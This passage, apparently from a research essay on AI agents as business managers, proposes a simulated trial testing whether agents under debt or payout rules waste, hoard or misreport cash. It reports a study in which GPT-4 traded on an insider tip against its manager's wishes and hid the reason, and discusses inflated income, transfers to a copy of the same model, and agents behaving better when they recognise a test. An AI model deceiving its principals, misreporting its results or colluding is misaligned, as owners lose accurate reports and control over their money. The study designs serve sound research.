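Few of these agents could mislead their owners about money, because the people running the trials could see the accounts directly. An older experiment tested whether a model would be honest with its manager. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company that needed better results. The model received an inside tip and often traded on it, although it had been told that its manager disapproved of insider trading. When it reported the trade, it usually hid the real reason.

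GPT-4 concealed its reasons for a trade, which is good evidence that a language model can mislead its principal without being told to. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and it didn't conceal how much money the company had. The company also stood to gain from the trade, so the model wasn't keeping a surplus for itself.

The Qwen agent's invoices show how an AI manager might overstate profit instead of hiding it. If someone had recorded them as sales, its business would have shown $12,350 in revenue despite receiving no money. If costs are ignored, a 30 percent payout rule would then have required the agent, which started with $300, to pay out $3,705. Owners who base payouts on profit need to check for imaginary income as well as inflated costs.

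### A trial with debt and payouts

None of these trials made an agent pay lenders or owners out of a surplus. A trial that did could simulate the firm from the example based on Stulz's model, which is equally likely to receive 60 or 140 in a year and has enough good projects to invest up to 80. The agent would see enough evidence to work out which projects were good, but the owner would see only the agent's reports.

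Researchers would assign agents at random to four groups. One group would have no obligation to pay out money. Agents in another would owe lenders 60 a year, and a different model would replace any agent that defaulted. A third group would have to pay out 43 percent of reported profit. In this simulation, reported profit equals the cash received if the agent reports honestly. The last group's budget would expire at the end of each year.

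The earlier calculations predict how much each group would lose in an average year, if agents paid what they owed and saved nothing for later:

| Group | Agent that spends everything | Agent that funds only good projects |
|---|---|---|
| No obligation | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| Debt payment of 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Payout of 43 percent of profit | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Expiring budget | 14.5 | 2.5 |

Debt and payouts would therefore help owners whose agents spent everything but harm owners whose agents were already careful. The expiring budget would make no difference in either case, though it would discourage an agent from hoarding cash.

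The researchers would first ask each model to value the same projects without giving it any money to invest. If a model identified a bad project in this exercise but funded it as manager, lack of skill would be an unlikely explanation. To test whether waste came from following instructions, they would also tell half the agents in each group to grow the firm and the other half to increase its value. If waste appeared only under the growth instruction, the owners could prevent it by changing the instruction.

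Retention needs a more direct test, in which the owner would ask the agents that had no payment obligation, partway through a good year, to return any cash their good projects couldn't use. An agent that had valued the projects correctly, understood the request and still kept the 60 would be acting against the owner's wishes. Researchers would also need to check that the agent knew how to make the payment, since Bottleneck Labs' first agent struggled with several payment systems.

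The simulator would keep its own ledger, so researchers could measure bad investment directly and compare the agent's reports with the true figures. To separate lies from errors, they could use Andon Labs' rule, which counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. Agents would also be able to prepay for computing and trade with a supplier run by a copy of the same model. Researchers could detect some transfers from payments above the market price and others from unused computing credit at the end of the year.

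Debt could reduce waste simply by leaving the agent with less to spend. The researchers could measure how much of the effect came from the smaller budget by adding a group from which the simulator automatically took 60 each year. If agents that could default wasted no less than agents in this group, the threat of replacement would have added nothing. The researchers could also replace some defaulting agents with copies of the same model, to see whether agents pay more reliably when their successor will be a different model.

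If half of the agents with no obligation funded a bad project, such a trial would need about 90 runs in each group to detect a fall to 30 percent by the usual statistical standards, or 360 runs for the original four groups. A Vending-Bench year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so at similar prices the trial would cost about $37,000 with Sol or $292,000 with Astra. Testing both instructions separately would double the cost, and researchers would have to repeat the trial with models from several developers before drawing conclusions about AI managers in general.

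A simulation would leave some doubt, because an agent that recognized the test might behave better than it would with real money. Real trials would need businesses that earn more than they can use, which Andon Market does not. Skyfall's plan to buy a company and put an AI system in charge might provide such a business. But the agent would have an instruction to double revenue, and without a second company for comparison, nobody could tell whether a debt payment or a required dividend had changed its behavior.
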